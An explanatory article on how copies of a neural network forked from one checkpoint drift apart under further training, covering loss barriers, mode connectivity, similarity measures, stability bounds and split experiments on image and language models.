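# Stability of networks forked from a shared checkpoint under further training

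## What a fork is and how its divergence is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it does with any input. Training adjusts these weights. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, and anyone who has one can copy it exactly and train each copy separately. Each copy trained this way is a fork, and forks of the same checkpoint are siblings. Researchers who study the stability of forked networks examine how far siblings drift apart during further training, and in which respects.

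Suppose a company gives each of a thousand customers a copy of the same assistant, a large language model, and each copy keeps learning from its own customer, such as a tax lawyer or a secondary school. The copies start out identical, but it is unclear how much they will still share after a year. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes something similar, in which personal models keep training on a user's text while in use (a technique known as dynamic evaluation) to emulate that user's values and preferences. For that purpose, the copies should diverge. But a company that tested the original assistant for safety would want the copies to stay similar enough for the results to apply to them too. No published experiment appears to follow many copies through long periods of separate training like this. The available evidence comes from shorter and more artificial splits, so applying it to the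 thousand assistants is extrapolation.

The copies might stay close, with their measured separation rising a little after the split and leveling off near zero, even though the lawyer and the school supply quite different text. Or they might diverge smoothly, with separation growing in proportion to the difference between their data streams, the sequences of examples or interactions on which each fork trains. Two tax lawyers' copies would then end up much closer together than a lawyer's copy and a school's. The remaining possibility is chaotic divergence, in which an arbitrarily small initial difference grows roughly exponentially until it saturates. The two lawyers' copies would then be about as far apart as any other pair.

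To tell smooth from chaotic divergence, an experimenter varies the size of the initial difference. Under chaotic divergence the separation d after t training steps follows, until it saturates,

d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt)

where λ is the growth rate. If λ is 0.01 per step, an initial difference a thousand times smaller postpones the separation by about 690 steps and leaves its final size unchanged. Under smooth divergence the final separation would be a thousand times smaller too. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, derived the exponential form as an upper limit for a simplified, linear model of training. In their actual runs tiny early changes did drive copies apart, but the separation did not grow exponentially. So an experiment can show extreme sensitivity to small differences without showing the growth law that the word "chaos" suggests.

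How far siblings diverge can also depend on the measure. Their weights may move far apart while their answers stay similar, and two siblings with the same average score may give different answers to many individual questions.

### What training does to the weights

Training needs a number that scores how badly the network is doing on some data, the loss. For a language model the usual loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest, and a gradient step moves the weights the opposite way:

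w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

Here w is the list of all weights, L the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the learning rate, which sets the step size. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so each step uses a mini-batch, a random sample of perhaps a hundred examples. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Two runs on the same dataset will normally see the examples in different orders, and image classifiers usually train on randomly cropped or flipped pictures as well. Together, these two sources of randomness make up SGD noise. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) made siblings differ by training them with different SGD noise.

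Copies of a network diverge only if something in their further training differs. When Kwok and colleagues trained two copies with the same data order, the same random alterations and deterministic arithmetic, they got identical networks. On ordinary hardware, even the arithmetic can vary slightly from run to run. Nearly everything varies among the thousand assistants, including the text, its order and its amount.

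Large models go through several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning comes later, is much shorter, and uses narrower data. Preference training pushes the model towards whichever of two or more answers a person or another model preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable.

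In reinforcement learning, unlike fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, the model generates part of its own training data. A small difference between two sibling forks changes what they produce, and therefore what they train on next. A deployed assistant that learns from conversations has the same feedback loop, since what the user types depends on the previous answer. Most controlled experiments on siblings use fixed datasets, so they leave this loop out.

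### Distance in weight space and the loss barrier

The simplest measure of separation is L2 distance, ordinary straight-line distance with one dimension for every weight:

‖w₁ − w₂‖ = √( Σᵢ (w₁ᵢ − w₂ᵢ)² )

The distance between two siblings' weights is easy to compute but hard to interpret. Frankle and colleagues wrote that it has "no clear interpretation". In their experiments, the distance between two siblings of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, was more than half the distance the network travels over its entire training, yet every network on the line between them reached full accuracy. Among the small image classifiers that Kwok and colleagues trained, performance tended to drop more along the line between siblings that were farther apart. In fine-tuned language models, distance had little or no relation to the size of this drop.

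That obstacle is the loss barrier. Take two siblings with weights w₁ and w₂ and blend them, weight by weight, in proportions a and 1 − a. As a runs from 0 to 1 the blend moves along the straight line from w₂ to w₁, and at each point it is a working network that one can test. The barrier is the largest rise above what the two ends would lead one to expect:

B = max over a from 0 to 1 of [ L(a·w₁ + (1 − a)·w₂) − baseline ]

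L may be the loss or the error rate. Suppose one sibling gets 8 per cent of test questions wrong, the other gets 10 per cent wrong, and the worst blend, at the midpoint, gets 30 per cent wrong. The baseline is 9 per cent, so the barrier is 21 percentage points. In practice, researchers test a modest number of blends. Frankle and colleagues tested 30, and Kwok and colleagues tested 11.

Papers differ in the baseline they subtract to measure a barrier. Frankle and colleagues subtract the mean of the two end values. Kwok and colleagues subtract the interpolated value, a·L(w₁) + (1 − a)·L(w₂), because it matches the definition of a convex (bowl-shaped) region, though they add that the choice hardly mattered for them since both ends had nearly the same loss. The choice can matter a good deal when siblings have learned from different data. If one sibling makes 5 per cent errors on a test, the other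 makes 25 per cent, and the error of the blends rises evenly from one to the other, the barrier is zero against the interpolated baseline but 10 points against the mean of 15, even though there is no bump on the line. The barrier also depends on the test data, so the lawyer's copy and the school's copy could have a low barrier on general questions and a high one on tax law.

Two networks with a barrier of about zero have linear mode connectivity ("mode" is an older word for a low-loss solution). Frankle and colleagues set the cut-off at 2 percentage points of error to allow for noise. A basin is a region of low loss whose members all connect in this way. A clear barrier shows that two siblings are in different convex basins. Inferring a shared basin from the lack of a barrier needs extra assumptions. Kwok and colleagues state these assumptions openly, and most of the field also makes them.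 Engineers can also use the barrier to check whether two siblings can be merged by averaging their weights, which requires the midpoint to work.

### Equivalent networks and curved paths

Networks that compute exactly the same function can still be separated by large distances and high barriers. One example starts with a network that has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight before passing it to the output. The incoming weights are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1, so one neuron handles positive inputs, the other handles negative inputs, and the network computes the absolute value of x.

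Swapping the two neurons changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1, leaves the outgoing weights as they were, and gives the same output for every x. But the weight vector moves from (1, −1, 1, 1) to (−1, 1, 1, 1), a distance of about 2.8, although its length is only 2. The midpoint between the two vectors is (0, 0, 1, 1), a network that outputs zero for every x.

Neural networks have permutation symmetry. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) explains that reordering the neurons of one layer reorders their outputs, and that reordering the next layer's incoming connections in the same way cancels the change exactly. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings (3,628,800 for ten neurons), and the counts for separate layers multiply. Independently trained networks will almost never settle on the same ordering, so a barrier between them may be due almost entirely to the difference in ordering. Researchers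 therefore search for the reordering of one network that best matches the other and measure the barrier again. The search may miss the best reordering, so the measured barrier is an upper bound on the lowest barrier that reordering could achieve.

Siblings' neurons are in the same order when they split. Crisostomi gives this as part of the reason models fine-tuned from one base connect so much more easily than models trained from scratch. It also makes a high barrier between siblings harder to attribute to differences in neuron order. Training could in principle reorder the neurons after the split, so a careful study checks for this.

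Networks have other symmetries besides permutations. In the small network above, multiplying a neuron's incoming weight by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the output unchanged. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) studies continuous symmetries like this one and derives cases in which the barrier on the straight line has no upper limit. A single neuron illustrates how this can happen. With weights 1 and 1 it multiplies a positive input by 1, and with weights 100 and 0.01 it does the same. The midpoint has weights 50.5 and 0.505, so it multiplies the input by about 25.5 instead of 1. This error grows without limit as the scaling factor increases.

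Straight lines are still used, even though they can mislead in this way, because low-loss curved paths exist almost everywhere. In *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and then trained six variants under different conditions. One used mini-batches of 4,000 pictures instead of 100, another used a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), and another started from much more widely scattered random weights. They connected each variant to the original by a path with one bend, and trained the bend's position to lower the loss along the path. Within a few epochs (passes through the data), every pair had a path on which all points did nearly as well as the ends.

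Kwok and colleagues leave curved paths aside partly because nearly every pair of networks would pass a test based on them, so the test could not distinguish siblings that stayed close from siblings that diverged. They cite theory and experiments suggesting that curved paths connect most or all good solutions. A curved path also doesn't help with averaging two models, because the average lies on the straight line between them.

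### Comparing what siblings do

For the company with a thousand assistants, weights matter only through behaviour. Functional similarity is likeness of outputs on the same inputs, whatever the weights. The crudest version compares average scores, and Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, warn that one number per model hides how the models differ. Item-level agreement asks whether two siblings behave alike on each single question. Its complement is the disagreement rate:

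D = (number of inputs on which the two answers differ) / (number of inputs)

Accuracy limits the range of D. If the siblings' error rates are e₁ and e₂, D lies between |e₁ − e₂| and e₁ + e₂ (or 1, if the sum is larger). Two siblings that are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions could differ on anywhere from none to 40 per cent of them.

Raw counts of differing answers need to be compared with the maximum that the networks' error rates allow. Frankle and colleagues tested two heavily pruned image classifiers (networks with most of their weights removed) that each had an error rate of about 11 per cent on 10,000 test pictures, so they could differ on at most 2,200. They differed on about 1,100, half the maximum. A pair that split later in training had 8.5 per cent error and differed on about 350 of a possible 1,700, or 21 per cent. This later pair also had no barrier between them, so both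 measures were lower. In the study's unpruned networks, however, the number of differing answers showed no relationship to the barrier. Linear mode connectivity is therefore weak evidence that two networks give the same answers on individual items.

Chance agreement needs a correction as well, above all for rare behaviour. Suppose two copies each refuse 5 per cent of requests, and which ones they refuse is unrelated. They will still agree on 90.5 per cent of requests, nearly always because both comply. Cohen's kappa removes this effect:

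κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two copies, κ is zero, which correctly indicates that they don't share a refusal policy. The choice of inputs matters just as much. Klabunde and colleagues point out that easy inputs can make models look alike, while inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal their differences.

Language models give probabilities as well as answers, and Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares these directly. If one sibling assigns probability pᵢ to each possible next token and the other assigns qᵢ, then

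KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the second sibling finds the first one's likely outputs more surprising. It catches differences that answers alone conceal. Let one copy say "yes" with probability 0.51 and another with 0.49: their most likely answers differ, but the divergence is only 0.0008. At 0.99 and 0.60 both copies favour "yes", and the divergence is 0.46. KL divergence changes if one exchanges the two models. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the survey lists, avoids this by comparing each model with the average of the two.

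The last family of measures compares the networks' internal representations. To compute centred kernel alignment, or CKA, one feeds both siblings the same inputs, records the activity of one layer in each, and builds a table for each network of how similar every pair of inputs looks in that layer. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) describes linear CKA as the cosine similarity between the two tables when each is written as a single list. It runs from 0 to 1, and reordering neurons does not change it. Kwok and colleagues report it as an angle, with 0 for identical representations, and found that siblings with no barrier between them still had an angle above zero. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that different measures of this kind give conflicting results, and describes a set of cases in which none of those tested predicted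 differences in performance on unfamiliar data better than chance. Two networks can also give similar outputs from dissimilar internal representations, so a low CKA alone does not show that behaviour has changed.

All of these measures compare two models at a time, so they can understate how much a group of a thousand copies disagrees. If each of 25 siblings departs from the common answer on its own separate 2 per cent of questions, any two of them disagree on only 4 per cent, but at least one sibling departs from the common answer on half of all questions. Klabunde and colleagues list a measure of this group-wide disagreement called ambiguity, which is the share of inputs on which at least two models in the group conflict.

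## What the mathematics of gradient descent predicts

The update rule of gradient descent determines how the gap between two copies of a network changes in one step. If the network has only one weight, and the copies have weights w₁ and w₂, the gap is d = w₂ − w₁. Each copy subtracts the learning rate η times its own gradient, so the gap changes by η times the difference between the two gradients. The gradients can differ both because the copies have different weights and because they train on different data.

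When the data are the same, only the positions matter. Across a small gap the gradient changes by about h·d, where h is the local curvature of the loss. It is positive in a bowl, negative on a ridge and zero on flat ground. One step then gives

d ← (1 − ηh) · d

When the data differ, the gradients would disagree even if both copies had the same weight. Call that disagreement g (the first copy's gradient minus the second's). Then

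d ← (1 − ηh) · d + η · g

With many weights, h is replaced by the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature (an eigenvalue). As long as the Hessian stays fixed, the equation holds separately along each direction.

### Three cases worked by hand

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1 and the two copies train on different data, giving them quadratic losses with the same curvature, h = 2, and minima 0.5 apart. At any given weight, their gradients differ by 2 × 0.5 = 1, so each step keeps 0.8 of the gap between the copies and adds 0.1. Starting from zero, the gap grows to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, reaches about 0.45 after ten steps and levels off at 0.5. This divergence is smooth, in that minima only 0.05 apart would make the gradient difference and every gap ten times smaller. In a flat direction, where h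 = 0, no curvature limits the gap, which grows by 0.1·g per step while the gradients differ by g. If the gradients differ only because of SGD noise that averages out to zero, the gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

On a ridge with h = −2, the copies separate even when they train on identical data. Each step multiplies the gap between them by 1.2, so a gap of one millionth takes about 76 steps to grow to about 1. A gap of one billionth takes about 114 steps, only 38 more.

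A bowl can also drive copies apart if it is too steep for the step size. With h = 22, ηh is 2.2 and the multiplier is −1.2. Each copy overshoots the bottom and lands farther up the opposite side, and the gap between the copies changes sign and grows by 20 per cent at every step. In a perfect bowl this ruins the training, because both copies climb without limit. Copies can separate this way and still learn only if the loss departs from a perfect bowl somewhere.

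### The Lyapunov exponent

The growth rate λ in the formula for chaotic divergence is the Lyapunov exponent:

λ = (1/t) · ln( d(t) / d(0) ), for very small d(0) and large t

For a single weight, λ equals the average of ln|1 − ηh| along the training path. The gentle bowl has λ = −0.22 per step, and the ridge and the steep bowl both have λ = 0.18. The definition assumes that both copies get the same data in the same order.

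A network with many weights has many Lyapunov exponents. The largest matters most because almost any small displacement has some component along the fastest-growing direction, and that component eventually dominates. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) explains this for the activity of random networks, not their training.

Siblings can end up in different places even without a positive long-run exponent. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) uses a toy loss, w⁴/4 − w²/2, with wells at −1 and 1 and a ridge at 0. The curvature is −1 on the ridge and 2 at the bottom of each well, so with η = 0.1 a gap between two copies grows by 10 per cent a step near the ridge and shrinks by 20 per cent a step near the bottom of a well. Two copies that start very close together on the same side of the ridge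 drift apart for a while and then converge, while two that start on opposite sides end up 2 apart, however close they were. In both cases each copy's long-run exponent is negative, because it spends nearly all its time in a well.

Raising η above 1 makes both wells unstable, because ηh then exceeds 2. Jiménez-González and colleagues find that as η rises further, the weight moves in repeating cycles whose length keeps doubling until the motion becomes chaotic.

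### Bounds for datasets that differ in one example

In *Train faster, generalize better* (2016), Hardt, Recht and Singer used a recursion of this kind to compare two runs whose datasets of n examples differ in one example. They wanted to show that a model that hardly depends on any single example will do about as well on new data as on its training data. But the two runs are also siblings with almost identical data streams.

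Both runs start from the same weights and pick examples by the same random draws. The gradient on any example has length at most L, and the curvature is at most β in absolute value. At each step, the runs have a 1/n chance of drawing the example on which they differ, and that step can widen the gap between their weights by at most 2ηL. Otherwise they draw the same example, and the change in the gap depends on the shape of the loss.

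| Shape of the loss | Step size | Largest multiplier of the gap on a shared example | Bound on the difference in loss after T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex (curvature at least γ, above zero) | constant, at most 1/β | 1 − ηγ | 2L²/(γn) |
| Convex | at most 2/β | 1 | (2L²/n) × the sum of the step sizes |
| Non-convex | at most c/t at step t | 1 + ηβ | roughly T^(βc/(βc+1)) / n |

The rows correspond to the gentle bowl, the flat direction and the ridge. With a million examples, L = 1 and 10,000 steps of size 0.1, the convex bound is 0.002. The proof for the non-convex case relies on the copies staying identical until they reach the one example that differs between their training sets, and the step size has usually shrunk considerably by then.

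These bounds limit how much the loss on any one example can differ, and Hardt and colleagues derive them from the gap in weights. Networks with nearby weights must therefore have similar losses, but networks with distant weights may or may not. They also show that weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, lowers the worst-case multiplier from 1 + ηβ to 1 + η(β − μ), where μ is the strength of the decay.

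The bounds weaken quickly as the data streams become less alike. Swapping k examples one at a time and adding up the changes gives k times the bound for one. Once all n examples differ, the convex bound on the weight gap is 2L times the sum of the step sizes, which is how far apart the copies would be if they had moved in exactly opposite directions at every step. The bound is therefore uninformative for the tax lawyer's assistant and the school's.

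In *Stability of SGD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found examples with convex and strongly convex losses that reach the existing bounds up to a constant factor, so those bounds can't improve by more than that without further assumptions. For non-convex losses with shrinking step sizes, they proved a tighter bound of about T^a/n^(1+a), where a is βc in the table. With a million training examples, ten million steps and a = 0.5, this bound is nearly seventy times smaller than the original, ignoring constants.

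At a constant step size, however, Zhang and colleagues proved that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. They constructed a non-convex loss and two datasets, differing in one example, for which the difference between the runs is at least e^(aT/2)/n² for some constant a. The growth comes from downward curvature, as on the ridge above, and requires that curvature to continue throughout training.

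The restriction to shrinking steps is also serious. Steps of size c/t add up so slowly that a million of them total about 14c, and a trillion only about 28c. Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, note that training might need exponentially many such steps to get near a solution. They prove stability for some non-convex losses without restricting the step size directly. Their main condition is that the gradient stays large wherever the loss is well above its minimum, which rules out poor local minima.

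They also give a counterexample in which changing one training example makes two copies of a one-weight network move apart. The network's loss has two wells of different depths, separated by a ridge at about 0.598. Both copies start on the ridge and use the whole dataset at every step. The changed example sends one copy left and the other right, and for some test input their losses end up at least 0.5 apart, no matter how large the dataset is.

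SGD from the same starting point is stable if both copies draw the same examples. The first example nearly always pushes both copies off the ridge in the same direction, and they finish close together. Half of the ordinary examples push to the right and half to the left, so if the copies drew independently, about half of all pairs would separate at the first step. The thousand assistants would not share their draws, so the stability proofs for SGD don't carry over to them directly.

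### The edge of stability

Ordinary training moves towards regions where the loss curves too steeply for the step size. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, studied gradient descent that uses the full dataset at every step. They found that the sharpness, meaning the largest curvature in any direction, typically hovers just above 2/η, where η is the step size (for η = 0.1, this is 20). The loss goes up and down over short periods but keeps falling over longer ones.

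In the sharpest direction the multiplier 1 − ηh is then close to −1, so a gap between siblings flips sign at each step without shrinking. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes how the weights swing back and forth along this direction once the sharpness passes 2/η. Because the loss is not exactly quadratic, the swings also move the weights slowly towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness and keeps the swings from growing without limit. The recursion with a fixed h omits this correction. The correction suggests that gaps between siblings in the sharpest directions persist but stay about as small as the swings, though this is an inference from how single runs behave.

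*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness under SGD settles below 2/η, and lower still with smaller batches. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, sharpness falls again late in training, according to *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023).

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, studied these questions in language models of 43 to 787 million weights. At more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, which holds the curvature fixed, and simulated further training on it. Negative curvature made the simulation diverge at any learning rate, although the real training stayed stable. Once they compensated for the negative curvature, the simulation at many checkpoints stayed bounded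 only up to about the learning rate used in training, which means that training was at the edge of stability. Training was no longer at this edge when batches were small enough or after a large enough cut in the learning rate.

Fine-tuning normally uses a lower learning rate than pretraining, so forks of a finished model may well train below the edge, where steep directions pull them back together. But lowering the learning rate does not remove the ridges. After the opening phase of training, the strongest negative curvature that Cai and colleagues measured was at most about a tenth of the sharpness. For plain gradient descent at the edge, ηh is 2 in the sharpest direction, so it could be as low as −0.2 in the most negatively curved direction. That gives a multiplier of 1.2, the same as on the ridge worked out above, which would enlarge a gap by a factor of about 10⁷⁹ over 1,000 steps.

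Real training doesn't follow the frozen approximation for that long. But the experiment compares a run with an approximation of itself, not with a sibling, so siblings could still drift apart while each trains stably.

### The kernel regime

In some networks training behaves as if there were no ridges at all. Close enough to the starting weights w₀, a network's output on an input x is nearly linear in the weights:

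f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

If this holds throughout training, the usual losses are convex. Siblings with the same data cannot then separate unless the step is too large, and siblings with different data diverge smoothly. A training step on one example x′ changes the output on x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀)

The neural tangent kernel, K, measures how much two inputs depend on the same weights. If K is close to zero for a question about capital gains and one about photosynthesis, a copy that learns from the first will hardly change its answer to the second. The company with the thousand assistants could calculate this from the checkpoint before releasing any copies.

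Very wide networks behave like this. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) cites proofs that training a sufficiently wide network from random weights is equivalent to regression with this kernel. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) shows, under assumptions about the data and the starting weights, that the kernel of a network of width m changes by an amount of order 1/√m over pretraining and fine-tuning combined, so a network a hundred times wider has a bound ten times smaller.

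Real language models have finite width and start fine-tuning from pretrained weights. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) extended the theory to pretrained starting points and tested when and how closely fine-tuning follows it on 14 language tasks. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* cites results in which regression with the pretrained model's kernel performed about as well as fine-tuning. Similar performance does not show that the two methods give the same individual answers.

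Fine-tuning can leave this regime, but an engineer can keep it there by penalising distance from the pretrained weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this penalty and gives an upper bound on how far the fine-tuned model can be from its linear approximation. The penalty also keeps siblings closer together in the recursion, because a term of (μ/2)·‖w − w₀‖² adds μ to the curvature in every direction. With μ = 3, the ridge with h = −2 becomes a shallow bowl with h = 1, and the multiplier falls from 1.2 to 0.9. In the gentle bowl, the same penalty reduces the final gap between the two copies from 0.5 to 0.2. It also makes each copy learn less from its own user.

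### Chaos at large step sizes

Researchers have measured positive Lyapunov exponents in training, though in small networks and at very high learning rates. Jiménez-González and colleagues trained a network with 784 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 10 outputs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Every step used all 60,000 training images, so there was no SGD noise. They made copies of the network with each weight shifted by at most 10⁻⁸ and tracked the gap between copies, measured as the sum of the differences between their weights. At a learning rate of 10, the gap grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. The exponent averaged about 0.68 per step over 50 starting points, which means the gap nearly doubled with each step of the exponential growth.

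At low learning rates, tiny differences in the starting weights did not grow exponentially. Exponential growth set in at rates between 1 and 10, and by about 7.5 nearly every starting point showed it. The network also reached 90 per cent accuracy in the fewest steps at about that rate, so sensitivity to tiny changes did not stop it from learning. The pattern held for other activation functions, a deeper network, a small convolutional network and CIFAR-10, although the accuracy target on CIFAR-10 was only 30 per cent. All these runs started from random weights, and the paper leaves the effect of mini-batches as an open question. The sibling networks in Kwok and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, did not separate exponentially.

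In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, a follow-up with the same MNIST network, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) reduced each run to a single number per step. In their examples at a learning rate of 10, two copies diverged after 20 to 24 steps. They also trained one network and 25 slightly altered copies at a range of learning rates. Below about 7.5, the final states stayed within a narrow band, and above it they spread out widely. They warn that networks can reach different solutions and still have almost indistinguishable accuracy curves.

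Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, proved that chaos occurs in a much simpler problem. The task is to find two vectors u and v whose product u·v equals a target number y. Writing s for ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² at the start, they show that gradient descent succeeds from almost every starting point if the step size is below

η* = min{ 1/|y| , 8 / ( s + √(s² − 16y(u·v − y)) ) }

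and fails above it. If y is 1 and u and v start as the single numbers 3 and 1, the critical step size is about 0.44. Close to the critical value, the result is unpredictable. However small a region of starting points one picks at the boundary, some points in it lead to solutions with small weights and others to solutions with arbitrarily large ones. The number of distinguishable paths grows at least as fast as 3^N with the number of steps N.

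Adding a penalty on large weights makes training less predictable, because the boundary between success and failure becomes a fractal. The estimated dimension of its two-dimensional projection is 1.249, compared with 1 for a smooth curve. With sufficiently small steps, the chaos and the fractal boundary disappear, and training with the penalty reliably finds the nearest solution. Even in the chaotic case without a penalty, every solution satisfies u·v = y, so two siblings that both succeed compute the same product however far apart their weights are.

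Liang and Montúfar found similar patterns in networks with two hidden layers, trained on 50 images from CIFAR-10. With 100 neurons per layer, the final sharpness closely followed 2/η at moderate step sizes η. At larger step sizes, it jumped between almost all values below 2/η. With 25 neurons per layer and a step size of 0.05, a map of 90,000 starting points showed fractal boundaries between good solutions, poor solutions and failure. The effect of a step size depends on its product with the curvature, so even 0.05 can be large. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) also reports fractal-like boundaries of trainability in decoder-only transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

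### Why large models need not follow the worst case

The exponential bounds combine worst-case assumptions. In Hardt and colleagues' non-convex case, the multiplier 1 + ηβ treats the largest curvature anywhere as if it were negative. At the edge of stability ηβ is at least about 2, so the bound allows a gap to triple at every step. Cai and colleagues' measurements suggest a multiplier nearer 1.2, and only for the part of the gap that lies along the direction of most negative curvature.

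The curvature also changes as the weights move. If a copy spends ten steps on the ridge with h = −2 and the next ten in the bowl with h = 2, the gap grows about sixfold and then shrinks to two thirds of its original size. The exponent depends on the average over the whole path, so negative curvature at every checkpoint does not by itself imply chaos. A direction that curves downward at one checkpoint may not do so a thousand steps later, and a gap that has started to grow along it may stop growing.

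None of this rules out chaos in large models, since the published exponents come from networks with fewer than a million weights. The theory also leaves out the feedback loop between a deployed assistant and its user. Suppose that, through this loop, a gap d makes the gradients of two copies disagree by κ·d. Putting this in place of g gives

d ← (1 − η(h − κ)) · d

With h = 2 and κ = 4, the gap between sibling networks grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step, even with a small step size and the same gentle curvature that previously kept them together. The size of κ for a real assistant is unknown.

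## Experiments with the same data in a different order

The simplest way to test whether forked networks diverge is to train them on the same examples in different orders. Frankle and colleagues did this with image classifiers, originally to learn why some heavily pruned networks train to full accuracy and others don't (the "lottery ticket" question). The method is now used beyond pruning research, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes linear mode connectivity as a standard tool for comparing forked runs.

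### The parent and its children

The experimenters train a network with random starting weights, the parent, for k steps, then make two copies of it, the children. Each child trains to the end of the schedule on the full dataset, with its own SGD noise. The experimenters then test 30 blends of the two finished children and call the parent stable at step k if the barrier is below the 2-point cut-off. They average over three sets of starting weights with three runs each, and repeat everything for many values of k.

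With k = 0, the siblings share only their random starting weights. For every network except one, the error on the line between them then rises to the level of random guessing, which is 90 per cent for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The exception is LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, whose error rises by less than a point. The other networks become stable later, but still fairly early in training:

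| Network | Data | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% | untrained | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | 24% |

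ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, so the last two rows come from a much harder task. The results in those rows also depend on whether the experimenters measure the barrier on test images, as in the table, or on training images. On training images, ResNet-50 becomes stable later than epoch 18, and Inception-v3 does not become stable at any split point in the study. The two measurements agree for the three smaller networks.

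The parent networks still have a lot to learn when they become stable. At that point, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 are closer to their random starting weights than to their final weights, and they make about three times as many errors as they will at the end of training. The two ImageNet networks are already more than halfway from their starting weights to their final weights.

For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, Frankle and colleagues also measured the barrier between siblings at every epoch after the split. Siblings with no barrier at the end of training generally had none at any earlier epoch either. But when a pruned version of VGG-16 was split at step 1,000, a barrier quickly appeared between the siblings and then shrank to nothing by the end of training.

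### Less time or a different starting point?

When the split comes later, the children start from a more developed network, but they also have fewer steps left in which to move apart. Children that split after the last step are identical. The barrier could therefore shrink as k increases simply because the children train separately for fewer steps.

Frankle and colleagues tested whether late-splitting siblings stay together only because they have less time to diverge. They gave every child a full-length training run, regardless of the split step k, and restarted the learning-rate schedule. If lack of time were the explanation, the extra steps should have produced barriers between these siblings. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment. Stability therefore depends on the parent's state at the split, and the basin in which its children will finish is determined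 early.

The control covered only ResNet-20 and VGG-16, not the ImageNet networks. Lack of time was already an unlikely explanation for the two networks it covered, since ResNet-20 children that split at step 2,000 still have 97 per cent of the schedule ahead of them. Children of the ImageNet networks split later in training, after between a sixth and a fifth of the schedule.

### The early phase and the near-linear phase

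Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, repeated the experiment with more measurements. In their ResNet-20 runs, the barrier between children fell close to zero if the parent had trained for two to five epochs before the split, which agrees with the earlier study's step 2,000 (about five epochs). They call the phase before this point chaotic, meaning that SGD noise determines which basin a child ends up in, but they did not measure an exponential growth rate. Kwok and colleagues later found that changing a single weight early in training can separate two copies.

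Fort and colleagues also tracked the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. The kernel changed rapidly during the first few epochs, then more slowly and steadily from about the time the barrier disappeared. The usual learning-rate cuts late in training could by themselves cause such a slowdown, so the team repeated the runs at a constant learning rate and saw the same pattern.

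To test how nearly linear the later phase is, they trained a network normally for a while, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and continued training the approximation. When they switched after three or four epochs, the final error was at most a third of the error from linearising at the start. When they switched after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs, the linear version did about as well as a fully trained network.

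Before that point, normal training kept an advantage, but much of it depended on a high learning rate. When Fort and colleagues compared linear training with normal training at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the usual rate, the gap between the two methods disappeared within the first few epochs, as did the barrier.

Siblings diverge smoothly in the kernel regime, so this result gives some reason to expect that they also diverge smoothly when trained with small steps after the early phase. But the comparison covers only error rates, not individual answers, and the linear approximation fit one of the other architectures less well. When the experimenters put the weights from linear training back into a real WideResNet (a wider relative of ResNet-20), its accuracy did not improve.

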